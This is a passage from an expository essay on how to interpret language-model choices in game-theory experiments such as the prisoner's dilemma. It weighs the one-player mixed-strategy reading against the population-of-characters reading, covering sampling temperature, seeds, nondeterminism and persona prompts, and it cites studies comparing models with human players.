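# Whether a sampled language model is one player or a population of players in game experiments

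## What is sampled when a language model plays a game

Researchers study how language models behave towards others by having them play games that experimental economists have long used with people. A language model is a program that continues a text, so a researcher can make it a player by describing a game and asking for a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If a researcher gives the same model the same description in 100 conversations, each with no memory of the others, and it answers "cooperate" in 60 of them, the cooperation rate is 60%.

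The meaning of the 60% cooperation rate is less obvious. On the one-player reading, the model is a single agent that cooperates with probability 0.6, and the researcher has observed 100 of its decisions. On the population reading, each conversation produces a different simulated character, and the researcher has sampled 60 cooperators and 40 defectors. On the levels reading, what to count depends on the claim the researcher wants to make, and the model itself is neither a person nor a crowd.

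The one-player and population readings predict the same count of single moves but different later moves within a conversation. Suppose the model has just cooperated and now faces a new partner in the same conversation. If it is one agent that randomises afresh each time, the chance of cooperation is still 0.6. If the conversation has sampled one of the 60 cooperators, the chance is close to 1. The difference matters to a firm that lets the model negotiate on its behalf. It also matters to a social scientist who uses the draws as stand-ins for human participants, because on the one-player reading she has one participant rather than 100.

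Experiments of this kind are common. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma 100 times on each of eight model configurations, all since superseded. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95 runs, and its o1, which writes out reasoning before it answers, cooperated in 16. Most of the other counts were within a few runs of 0 or 100, where it makes little practical difference whether the model is read as one player or a population (a population of 96 cooperators and 4 defectors behaves almost like a single cooperator). Other experiments have found intermediate rates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a ten-round version and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% under the same game and prompt. It describes the differences as "strategic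 personalities", which treats each model as one player.

### The games

The prisoner's dilemma here has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Each cell gives the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each scores 1 instead of the 3 they would have scored by both cooperating.

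A pure strategy is a complete plan that names a definite action at every point where the player might have to move. In the one-shot game the only plans are "cooperate" and "defect". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans; the player draws one plan before the game starts and then follows it. "Cooperate with probability 0.6" is a mixed strategy, but an odd one for a player who cares only about points. Against a partner who cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q, which is at least one point more. Anyone who calls the 60% a strategy is therefore either assuming something about what the player wants or using the word loosely.

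The same literature also uses the dictator game, in which one player splits a sum, such as 100 points, with a partner who has no say. In a public goods game, each member of a group keeps an endowment or puts it into a shared pot that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally, so free-riders gain at the others' expense. In matching pennies, two players each pick one of two sides. One wins if the sides match, the other wins if they differ, and any predictable player loses. Because mixing is sensible in matching pennies, the game is the natural test of whether a model can mix at all.

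### How a choice comes out of the model

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The usual conversion is the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. Suppose the prompt asks for a single letter, A for cooperate or B for defect, and only these two tokens have appreciable probability. Let A score 1.405 and B score 1.

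| Temperature | Probability of A (cooperate) | Probability of B (defect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Lowering the temperature increases the top token's lead in probability, and raising it reduces that lead. The formula is undefined at temperature zero because it divides by the temperature, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. In theory, the model that cooperated 60 times in 100 would then cooperate every time, even though its scores had not changed.

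So the cooperation rate belongs to a configuration (a model version together with its prompt and sampling settings), not to the model alone. This matters because experimenters use different temperatures. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve published experiments. Three used temperature 0, five used 1, one used 0.7, and two tried several values and found no significant difference. The four models they then tested had default temperatures of 1 (GPT-4o), 0.7 (Qwen2.5-7B), 0.6 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.3 (DeepSeek-V3). If all four gave A and B the scores in the example, they would cooperate 60%, 64%, 66% and 79% of the time, and a reader might well conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was the kindest model, even though only the temperatures differed.

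A second common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales them to sum to one. A top-p of 0.9 leaves the 60–40 split unchanged, because A alone does not reach 0.9. With a 95–5 split, A reaches 0.9 by itself, so the software drops B and the defection rate falls from 5 in 100 to zero. Under the population reading, the few defectors would have disappeared because of a sampling setting unrelated to the players.

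Many current models write a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and then the last token is only the end of the story. The probability of cooperating becomes a sum over every reasoning text r that the model might write:

P(cooperate) = Σ P(r) × P(cooperate | r)

Suppose that in 62% of samples the model reasons its way to mutual benefit and then cooperates 95% of the time, while in the other 38% it reasons that defection has the higher payoff and then cooperates 3% of the time. The overall cooperation rate is 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.03, or about 0.60, the same as before. But the final letter is now nearly determined by the reasoning that precedes it, and nearly all the randomness is in that reasoning. The table above no longer predicts the effect of temperature, because temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the answer.

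Reasoning can also greatly change how often a model cooperates. In a one-shot public goods game, Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% when the prompt made it work through 15 reasoning steps first. Each condition is a separate configuration with its own distribution of choices, and neither is obviously what GPT-4o "really" does.

### Which draws are independent

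When the model version, prompt and sampling settings are fixed, each fresh conversation starts from the same text and so from the same probabilities. The software uses new random numbers each time, and nothing written in one conversation reaches another. The 100 answers are therefore independent draws from one distribution. This is a fact about the sampling procedure, so it holds under all three readings. Someone who thinks the model is one player will describe the draws as an agent randomising 100 times with its memory wiped in between, while someone who thinks it is a population will describe them as 100 characters picked at random from a very large pool.

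Moves within one conversation are not independent, because each depends on the text so far. Wang and colleagues asked their models for 25 budgeting decisions, either one at a time with the earlier exchanges left in view or all together in one prompt. Llama and Qwen chose less consistently when asked for all the decisions at once, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek were unaffected. In either format, 100 conversations of 25 decisions are not 2,500 independent draws. The later section on statistics discusses how many independent draws they are equivalent to.

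Clearing the model's memory does not remove the dependence if the prompt includes the history. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), for example, ran a collective-risk game on five commercial models. Six players start with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, pay 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining money with a probability that the experimenters vary. Every move came from a separate call with no memory of earlier calls, but each prompt listed what all six players had paid in every earlier round. The six choices within a round are independent given that history, but the choices over the whole game are not, because one generous opening can change what everybody does afterwards. The paper therefore treats the game, not the move, as the unit of analysis.

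For the same reason, a cooperation rate from a repeated game needs more careful interpretation than one from a single round. In the 25-model comparison, Gemini 3 Pro had an overall rate of 56.8%, close to the 60% in the opening example. But in its representative transcript, it cooperated up to round nine and defected in round ten. An average over moves like those doesn't give the probability of cooperation in any particular round.

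When a model runs on someone else's servers, researchers partly have to take it on trust that its settings are fixed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unannounced changes behind commercial interfaces alter outputs over time. Some providers have also removed sampling controls. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both temperature and top-p. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) set the temperature to 1 for commercial models wherever the interface allowed it, and had full control of sampling only for the open models he ran on his own hardware.

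It is sensible to collect the draws quickly and record which settings are unknown. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) made 200 fresh calls to each model within three minutes on one morning, without setting temperature, seed or top-p, and recorded the providers' defaults as unknown. It also checked that each model's replies all carried the same model name. These steps make it likely that each model ran under a single configuration, though they don't reveal what it was.

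### Why a seed is not a person

The seed is the number that starts the random number generator used in sampling. Nothing in this process justifies treating 100 seeds as 100 participants, or seed 17 as a recognisable individual whom the researcher can bring back for another game.

In the simplest sampler, the software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains a random number. If A (cooperate) has probability 0.6 and B (defect) has 0.4, A covers the stretch from 0 to 0.6 and B covers the rest. Suppose seed 17 yields 0.3. The model answers A, so seed 17 looks like a cooperator. Now suppose the labels are swapped, so that A means defect and B means cooperate, and that the model still cooperates with probability 0.6. A now covers 0 to 0.4. Seed 17 still yields 0.3 and the model still answers A, but that answer now means defect, even though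 the model's tendency to cooperate has not changed. The seed fixes a position along the list of tokens, and the action at that position depends on the prompt, so the seed does not carry a character from one prompt to another.

Reusing a seed causes the opposite problem on a server set up to be fully reproducible, where the same seed and prompt return the same text even above temperature zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this feature for SGLang, software for running models on one's own machines. A hundred runs with the same prompt and seed on such a server would be one draw copied 100 times.

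Commercial services promise less reproducibility. OpenAI's 2023 guide to its seed setting promises only a best effort and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Microsoft warns that some variation is still common even when the seed and the reported server configuration both match. Setting a seed on these services only requests similar output, so the seed is an even weaker stand-in for an individual.

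### Temperature zero

Some researchers set the temperature to zero to remove the variation that comes from sampling, but the outputs of hosted models still vary somewhat. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sent identical prompts repeatedly at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs from GPT-4o-mini and about 9% from Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new text.

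The same prompt can produce different text because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025 how this affects the text users receive. A server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The model's token scores therefore shift very slightly with the load. When two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, the shift can reverse their ranking, and the text then continues from a different word.

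The laboratory asked the model Qwen3-235B for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were identical. The randomness at temperature zero is thus a by-product of how companies run their servers, and it would be hard to argue that the model, or any character in it, is choosing to vary.

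How much this matters for a game depends on how much text comes before the choice. In the 60–40 example, the gap between the two scores is far larger than a rounding error, so a one-letter answer should come out the same every time. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that in a reasoning model, minor rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought. Repeated play can also amplify small differences, because one changed move appears in every later prompt.

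Huynh and colleagues measured how much repeated games varied in their collective-risk experiment, whose five models included the same version of Qwen3-235B. They ran ten games under each condition and counted two games as the same only if each of the six players made the same ten moves in both. The ten games produced 6.6 distinct records on average at temperature 0.7 and 5.5 at temperature zero, so switching sampling off removed surprisingly little of the variety. These averages probably understate the variety in most of the models. Nearly every Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player contributed exactly 2 in every round, so its games were almost all alike, and the other four models must have averaged about eight distinct records in ten games at temperature 0.7.

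For all five models, players' average total payment over the ten rounds, out of a possible 40 units, differed by no more than about 0.3 units between the two temperatures. The level of contribution was steady enough for a researcher who wants the average. The sequence of moves was unstable, however, which makes it hard to treat play at temperature zero as the model's single true plan. Huynh and colleagues describe a replay of their games as a new sample from the same design, and that description also fits games played at temperature zero.

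## The view that the model is one player with a mixed strategy

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) repeats the textbook definition of a game as a set of players, the actions open to each, and each player's preferences over the outcomes. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise. Under these definitions, a player doesn't need a body, memory of earlier games or any sense of being the same individual from one game to the next.

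Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers the software uses to compute token scores. Once a researcher has also fixed the sampling settings, each description of a situation leads to one set of probabilities over actions. The model therefore has a behaviour strategy, a rule that gives the probability of each action at each point in the game. In a one-shot game, each player moves only once, so the rule amounts to a mixed strategy, such as "cooperate with probability 0.6". A player with that strategy would make independent draws with the same probabilities as the model.

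All 100 answers also come from the same weights. Before the first token appears, conversation 1 and conversation 100 differ only by a random number, so anyone who counts 100 players has to explain what makes them different players.

Preferences are the hardest part of the definition to apply to a model, since nobody pays it and its points buy nothing. Economists often avoid this problem by inferring a player's preferences from its choices. LIRIS, a computer science laboratory in France, makes this inference explicitly in its notes on a dictator game, taking a model's split of $100 to reflect its "intrinsic preferences". LIRIS asked each model 30 times at a temperature of 0.7.

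Early experiments made similar assumptions. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) set out to find the preferences over fairness and cooperation "embedded" in AI. GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of their prisoner's dilemmas, against about 37% for people in laboratory experiments. In their replication notes, they give the model and the dates of the runs, in June 2023, but no temperature, and they warn that a rerun won't give exactly the same results. If the model is one player, the comparison with people is a little odd, because it sets one player's probability of cooperating against an average over many people.

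In the 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues minimised randomness by setting the temperature to 0 and asking for one-token answers. They describe the models as agents and players, and call GPT-4 "unforgiving". In their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 always cooperated with an opponent that always cooperated. When the opponent defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected until the end. This is a pure strategy called grim trigger. The result held under most changes to option order, labels and currency, although GPT-4 started cooperating again when told that the other player could make mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that a configuration can play in a recognisable way, but it provides little evidence about mixing, because the temperature setting had all but ruled that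 out.

### Whether temperature and prompt belong to the player

A 60% cooperation rate is harder to explain as one player's preference. Suppose the player cares about its partner's points as well as its own, and values each of the partner's points at w of its own. If the partner cooperates with probability q, then cooperating costs the player 1 + q points on average and gives the partner 4 − q more. The player is indifferent only when

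w = (1 + q) / (4 − q)

With q = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.47. A player with a w of 0.46 should always defect, and one with a w of 0.48 should always cooperate. It would be quite a coincidence if a model's concern for others were exactly at the threshold.

Someone who still wants to call the model one player can accept the probabilities as a fact about the player, whether or not a rational agent would want them. The temperature and the prompt then belong to the player too, because they help determine the probabilities. Someone could instead treat sampling as noise added to an underlying choice, and take the most likely token as that choice.

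If the whole configuration is the player, a researcher can sample it repeatedly and average the results. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), for example, repeated each 100-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times at a temperature of 0.7 and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a tournament against classical strategies, with 20 random seeds for each pairing. It describes the player as something the researchers construct by prompting, and warns that including the sentence "Defecting is a great strategy in this game" in the prompt would heavily bias the data.

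That warning is hard to state if the prompt is part of the player, because the loaded prompt would then create a different player, and the data would describe that player accurately. The payoffs in a prompt describe the game, an instruction to be generous describes the player, and the order of the two options describes neither. Counting the whole prompt as part of the player makes the one-player reading easy to defend, but a firm that rewords its prompt can then no longer rely on the old measurements.

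Whether temperature matters in practice seems to depend on the game. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) scored play in eight games at six temperatures. These are its scores for two of them:

| Temperature | Public goods game | Divide the Dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3 | 69.3 |
| 0.2 | 10.7 | 67.0 |
| 0.4 | 17.8 | 67.6 |
| 0.6 | 18.0 | 67.9 |
| 0.8 | 36.5 | 72.8 |
| 1 | 41.2 | 68.1 |

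Other researchers also disagree about the effect of temperature. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) ran 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the open model Mixtral 8x7B and concluded that even a temperature of 0.1 "can drastically change the agent's strategy". By contrast, *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that temperature had very little effect on repeated choices between two options. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) used guessing games to estimate how many steps ahead a model reasons about its rivals, and the estimates barely changed with temperature.

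The softmax formula suggests one reason for the disagreement. A model that cooperates 99% of the time at temperature 1 would cooperate 99.99% of the time at 0.5, a difference too small to detect in 100 draws, while the earlier 60–40 model would move to 69–31. A finding that temperature makes no difference may therefore only mean that the model was already nearly certain. Temperature affects intermediate cooperation rates most, and these are also the only rates for which a mixed strategy is an interesting description.

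### Reading the most likely token

Herr and colleagues analysed the most probable token instead of the sampled one because they wanted the models' "underlying behaviour, independent of this randomness". They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B on the prisoner's dilemma and on the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. Each game had 16 prompts, which varied the order of the options, the payoffs attached to each label, and whether each player was described as caring about its own gain or the common gain. They ran every prompt 100 times.

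When the models answered directly, a single temperature of 1 was enough, because temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. When the models reasoned first, Herr and colleagues used temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, because the final answer depends on the sampled reasoning. In the earlier example, 62% of reasoning texts nearly always led to cooperation and the rest nearly always to defection. Reading the top answer token after each text would give a cooperation rate of 62% instead of 60%, so it would not be a much purer measure.

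Setting the temperature to 0 for the reasoning as well gives a single answer, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose 40% of sampled texts open by comparing payoffs and end in defection, 35% open with mutual benefit and end in cooperation, and 25% open with the partner's expectations and also end in cooperation. The model then cooperates in 60% of samples. At temperature 0 it always takes the most common opening, so it always defects. It isn't obvious which result should count as the underlying choice.

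Even when a model answers without reasoning, its top token may reflect something as shallow as the order of the options. In the prisoner's dilemma with direct answers, GPT-4o chose the option labelled A 31% of the time when the prompt listed A first and 75% when it listed A second. Llama-3-8B chose A every time when it came first and half the time when it came second. These percentages are not evidence of mixing, because each listing order covered eight prompts, and 100 runs of one prompt should nearly always give the same top token. The 75% probably means that six of the eight prompts favoured A. The 100 runs also make the paper's significance tests look stronger than they are, because repeating a nearly fixed answer adds almost no information.

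Herr and colleagues themselves doubt that such choices measure cooperativeness. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o often picked the option with the largest possible common gain even when it was wrong for the preferences in the prompt, which the researchers attribute to skewed attention to large payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning also raised the share of cooperative choices from 43% to 69% for GPT-4-Turbo but lowered it from 72% to 60% for GPT-4o.

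Top-token analysis also discards information. It classifies a model that cooperates with probability 0.51 and one that cooperates with probability 0.99 as cooperators, although a partner would soon notice the difference. For a firm that will run the model at temperature 1, the probability of cooperation is more useful than the most likely action.

### Whether models differ as individuals do

If each model is one player, models should differ from one another in stable ways, as people do. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences in ratings of words. They gave ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) more than 100,000 words and asked for ratings on 14 scales, such as how arousing a word is or how strongly it suggests a gender. Each model rated each word five times at temperature 1. With about 74.9 million ratings in hand, they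 split each one into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + residual

The word term is the part of a rating that all the models share. The model term captures a model's tendency to rate all words a little high or a little low. The model × word term captures a model's tendency to rate particular words differently from the other models, after accounting for the first two terms. Kriegmair and Wulff call this individuality. The residual is the variation between repetitions.

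On average, agreement between models accounted for 32.1% of the variance and individuality for 16.9%. The individual share ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for gender association. It was far too large to be chance, since simulated data without individuality gave at most 0.033%. Individuality was also consistent across scales. A model's deviations on the other 13 scales predicted its deviations on a given scale 1.74 to 3.43 times better than other models' deviations did.

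This is good evidence that models have stable characteristics of their own, but it concerns word ratings, not games, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict other behaviour. The 16.9% would also be the wrong figure to apply to cooperation. If one model had a general disposition to cooperate, and so cooperated more than the others in every game, the same analysis would put that difference in the model term, which the paper treats as bias. The individuality term would reflect a model's cooperation only if it was unusually cooperative in some games and not in others.

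Kriegmair and Wulff's results also count against treating sampling as mere noise. For all ten models, the average of five sampled ratings matched human ratings better than the single answer at temperature 0. The gain in correlation was small, 0.032 on average, but it suggests that the spread of answers carries some information.

### Whether people are more stable

One objection is that people are much more consistent than models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave 60 people personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, and found correlations of 0.716 to 0.931 between the two sets of scores. They also ran the same questionnaires 100 times on each of four models, all since superseded, and found variances from about 1 to 14.6 on the Big Five scales. They concluded that the models were significantly less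 stable than people, and proposed that a model's personality is a distribution with a mean and a variance.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it measures people and models differently. A correlation shows whether people keep their places relative to one another, while a variance shows how far one model's scores spread. To compare them, one needs to know how much the people differed. Extraversion scores run from 12 to 60. Suppose, for illustration, that the 60 people's scores had a standard deviation of 7 points. Their retest correlation of 0.889 would then imply a variance within each person of about

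(1 − 0.889) × 7² ≈ 5.4

GPT-4o's variance on the same scale was 5.1, DeepSeek's was 5.9, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 10.6, so the smallest models may well be less stable than people, but the larger ones may not be. The researchers also report fixing the random seeds. If the software had used those seeds, it should have produced 100 identical questionnaires, so it isn't clear what caused the variation.

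Measuring the gap better would still not refute the one-player reading, because a player with a mixed strategy is supposed to vary its choices. The objection is stronger for questionnaires, because a person has no reason to randomise when asked whether she is talkative. A player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no obvious reason to randomise either.

### A mixture that nobody chose

The other main objection is that a 60% cooperation rate describes the output and need not be a strategy that any player chose. A goalkeeper who decides to dive left half the time, so that penalty takers can't predict him, has chosen his probabilities. But choices can also vary at some rate without anyone having chosen that rate. To mix deliberately, a player must select a distribution and then make choices that follow it. Foster's experiments separate these two steps, and one of his results shows how misleading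 an observed mixture can be.

The model Gemma 4 played a version of matching pennies where each player should choose each action half the time. It reasoned before answering, and in all 1,440 replies it chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts to cancel out presentation effects, so each action's overall share was exactly 50%. This matched the equilibrium even though the model had not mixed. Researchers who report a mixed strategy from pooled prompts should check each prompt variant separately to catch this.

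One reply is that experimenters don't observe human mixing directly either. They infer a person's strategy from a sequence of choices. Foster points out that in laboratory games people's combined choices often come close to the equilibrium while individual players depart from it, so the combined choices are poor evidence about any one person. People also respond to the labels and positions of options. It would be unfair to require proof of intention from a model when economists have never required it from a person.

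I think this reply succeeds for prediction.

If a model cooperates in 60% of samples, a partner who meets it once, in a fresh conversation with the same configuration, faces a 60% chance of cooperation, whether or not that rate reflects a deliberate choice. The mixed-strategy view describes these odds well, but it explains less well why the model cooperates. With people, researchers can support the inference to a deliberate strategy by changing the payoffs and checking that the mix shifts as such a strategy would. A cooperation rate from one prompt is not enough for this check. When the model reasons first, it usually argues for one definite action in each response, and the 60% appears only when a researcher counts the responses.

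## The view that the samples are a population of characters

A population explains a 60% cooperation rate more easily than a single player does, because nobody's concern for a partner has to equal exactly 0.47, the threshold from the earlier example. If each conversation produces a different character, those who value the partner's points at more than 0.47 cooperate and the rest defect, so 60% is the share of characters above the threshold. A response that argues for one definite action can then be read as coming from a character with a clear preference.

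Training gives a reason to expect many characters. A language model learns to predict the next token in text written by a vast number of people, some generous and some selfish. A description of a game doesn't reveal which kind of person is about to reply, so a model that predicts well must give some probability to each. On this view, the 60% is the predicted probability that the next writer would cooperate, and each sampled reply comes from one such writer.

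### How a conversation narrows the characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop this idea for chatbots. They start from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to be helpful or polite. A developer can turn it into a chatbot by putting a short description of the assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's words. The model then continues this script with what a character of that description would plausibly say.

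Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play, but they find the comparison with an actor slightly misleading, because an actor studies a part in advance, whereas a model has no fixed part when the conversation begins. Improvised theatre is a better comparison. At each point many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new line makes some less likely. They credit this picture to Janus's "Simulators" (2022), and call the model together with its sampling software a simulator and the characters simulacra.

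Shanahan and colleagues' main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and answers questions about it, but a chatbot only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, without picking an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then has the software regenerate the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. That couldn't happen if it had settled on an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is undecided in the same way. They add that a chatbot could easily avoid the problem in the game by writing the object down in hidden notes.

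In a game, Bayes' rule describes the narrowing:

P(character | text so far) = P(character) × P(text so far | character) / P(text so far)

Suppose 50 of every 100 characters always cooperate, 30 always defect and 20 toss a coin each time. The first move is then to cooperate 60% of the time. A cooperative first move rules out the defectors and half of the coin-tossers, leaving 50 cooperators and 10 coin-tossers.

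| Cooperative moves so far | Always cooperate | Toss a coin | Always defect | Chance that the next move is cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 92% |
| 2 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 95% |

For a single agent that randomises afresh at every move, the last column would stay at 60%.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that a base model has no "true authentic voice". If they are right, a researcher can ask only which characters a prompt makes likely, not how cooperative the model itself is. They don't claim that the characters exist as separate objects inside the network. They also limit the paper to base models, and note that the further training behind commercial chatbots can reduce a model's creativity. The limit matters because the game experiments described so far mostly used models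 that had this further training.

### Variety from sampling or from prompts

Researchers have used two versions of the population reading. In an implicit population, every conversation has the same prompt, so the mix of characters has to come from the model through sampling alone. In an explicit population, the researcher chooses the mix and writes the characters into the prompts, for example by telling the model in one conversation that it is greedy and in another that it is fair.

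Social scientists took up the idea quickly. Researchers have borrowed the term "algorithmic fidelity", meaning how faithfully a model reproduces human responses, from Argyle and colleagues' *Out of One, Many: Using Language Models to Simulate Human Samples* (2023). Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used models to rerun classic experiments with simulated participants, including the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior*, report comparing four human results with the model's trend line. Three fell almost on the line, and the fourth was less than 10% away.

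Horton's paper on "homo silicus" (2023) shows why many researchers moved to explicit populations. He gave GPT-3 a series of dictator games, including one in which the player could keep 600 and give the other player 300, or keep 500 and give 700. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues summarise his results in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025). With no instructions about preferences, the most advanced version always chose the option with the larger total and gave the same answer every time he repeated a game, so the implicit population had, in effect, one member. When Horton told the model to care only about fairness, only about the total or only about its own payoff, it chose accordingly. To reproduce human choices, he needed a mixture of 52% selfish, 32% efficient and 15% fairness-minded players.

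Sreedhar and Chilton also assigned personalities. In five-round ultimatum games, they made each player greedy or fair and compared two arrangements. In one, a single GPT-4 conversation wrote the strategies and moves of both players. In the other, a separate GPT-4 agent played each part. Over 40 games per arrangement, play was consistent with human behaviour 88% of the time with separate agents and 50% with a single conversation. Most of the errors with separate agents were strategies that didn't fit the assigned personality. The single-conversation games are a problem for counting one draw as one player, because each conversation contains two players.

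### Participants made from prompts

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, built a much larger explicit population of 450 "participants" played by GPT-3.5. They wrote 15 role prompts, three each for cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish and control groups. One selfish role was "a shrewd businessperson". For each role, they drew 30 random combinations of other prompt settings, which determined whether the model explained its choices, how the prompt labelled and ordered the options, which pronoun it used for the partner, and whether the text was in capitals.

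Each participant played a six-round prisoner's dilemma three times against each of four programmed partners, on each of three versions of GPT-3.5 and at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.6. That makes 72 games per participant and 32,400 in all. Because a participant was a fixed prompt, participant 3 could play on the March version of GPT-3.5 and again on the November version. The individual in this design is the reusable prompt, rather than the model or a single draw from it.

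The roles clearly affected average cooperation, which was 67% in the altruistic group, 62% in the cooperative group, 56% in the control group, 41% in the selfish group and 34% in the competitive group. Temperature had very little effect on average cooperation, and Phelps and Russell left it out of their final statistical model. Their result is good evidence that prompts can produce characters with different attitudes. It provides little evidence on whether sampling alone can do so, because the prompts supplied most of the variety and the temperature comparison used averages.

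Participants with the same attitude also differed in their tendency to cooperate. The statistical model gives each participant its own baseline, and these baselines had a standard deviation of 0.99 on the log-odds scale. If a typical participant cooperated 56% of the time, one a standard deviation above would cooperate about 77% of the time, and one a standard deviation below about 32%. Phelps and Russell compare the prompt settings behind this variation with the age or IQ of human participants, which researchers sample at random and can't fully control.

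The comparison holds statistically, since both kinds of variation need to be averaged out. But capital letters are part of the instructions a participant reads, not a trait like age that she keeps in the next experiment. The random draws could also repeat a combination, and with only 216 possible combinations, the 30 draws for each role would contain about 28 different prompts on average. It seems more accurate to describe the 450 participants as 15 characters, each tested under nearly 30 versions of the instructions.

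### Matching people without personas

Cera Palatsi and colleagues doubt that an implicit population arises by itself. Reviewing earlier work, they write that each model instance "effectively acts as a single subject". But they also report that their own experiment reproduced population-level human behaviour without personas. Whether these statements conflict depends on what they sampled and which aspects of human behaviour they matched.

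They copied an experiment in which more than 500 people played one-round games at a festival in Barcelona in 2014. Each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned between 0 and 10 points and the defector earned between 5 and 15. Varying these last two payoffs gave 121 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games. In a snowdrift game, each player's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does.

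For each game, the researchers sampled 20 plays from each of three small open models, at a temperature of 0.8 and under the standard prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The tested model wrote a long answer, and another model checked its logic and extracted the choice. If the check failed, the tested model played again, although the researchers switched off the check for games that kept failing. The 20 recorded plays are therefore a filtered sample. One-letter answers, without the long answer or the check, had looked almost random. The researchers also chose the wording of the reasoning and checking prompts to maximise cooperation in games where a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector, which may explain some of the later agreement with people in those games.

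They then compared the share of cooperative plays in each game with the share of people who had cooperated. The best match was Llama-3.1-8B, whose rates correlated at 0.89 with the human rates, with a mean squared difference of 0.031, or a typical gap of about 18 percentage points per game. Standard game theory predicted the human rates less well, with a correlation of 0.78 and a typical gap of about 31 points. Overall, Llama cooperated in 40% of plays and people in 48%.

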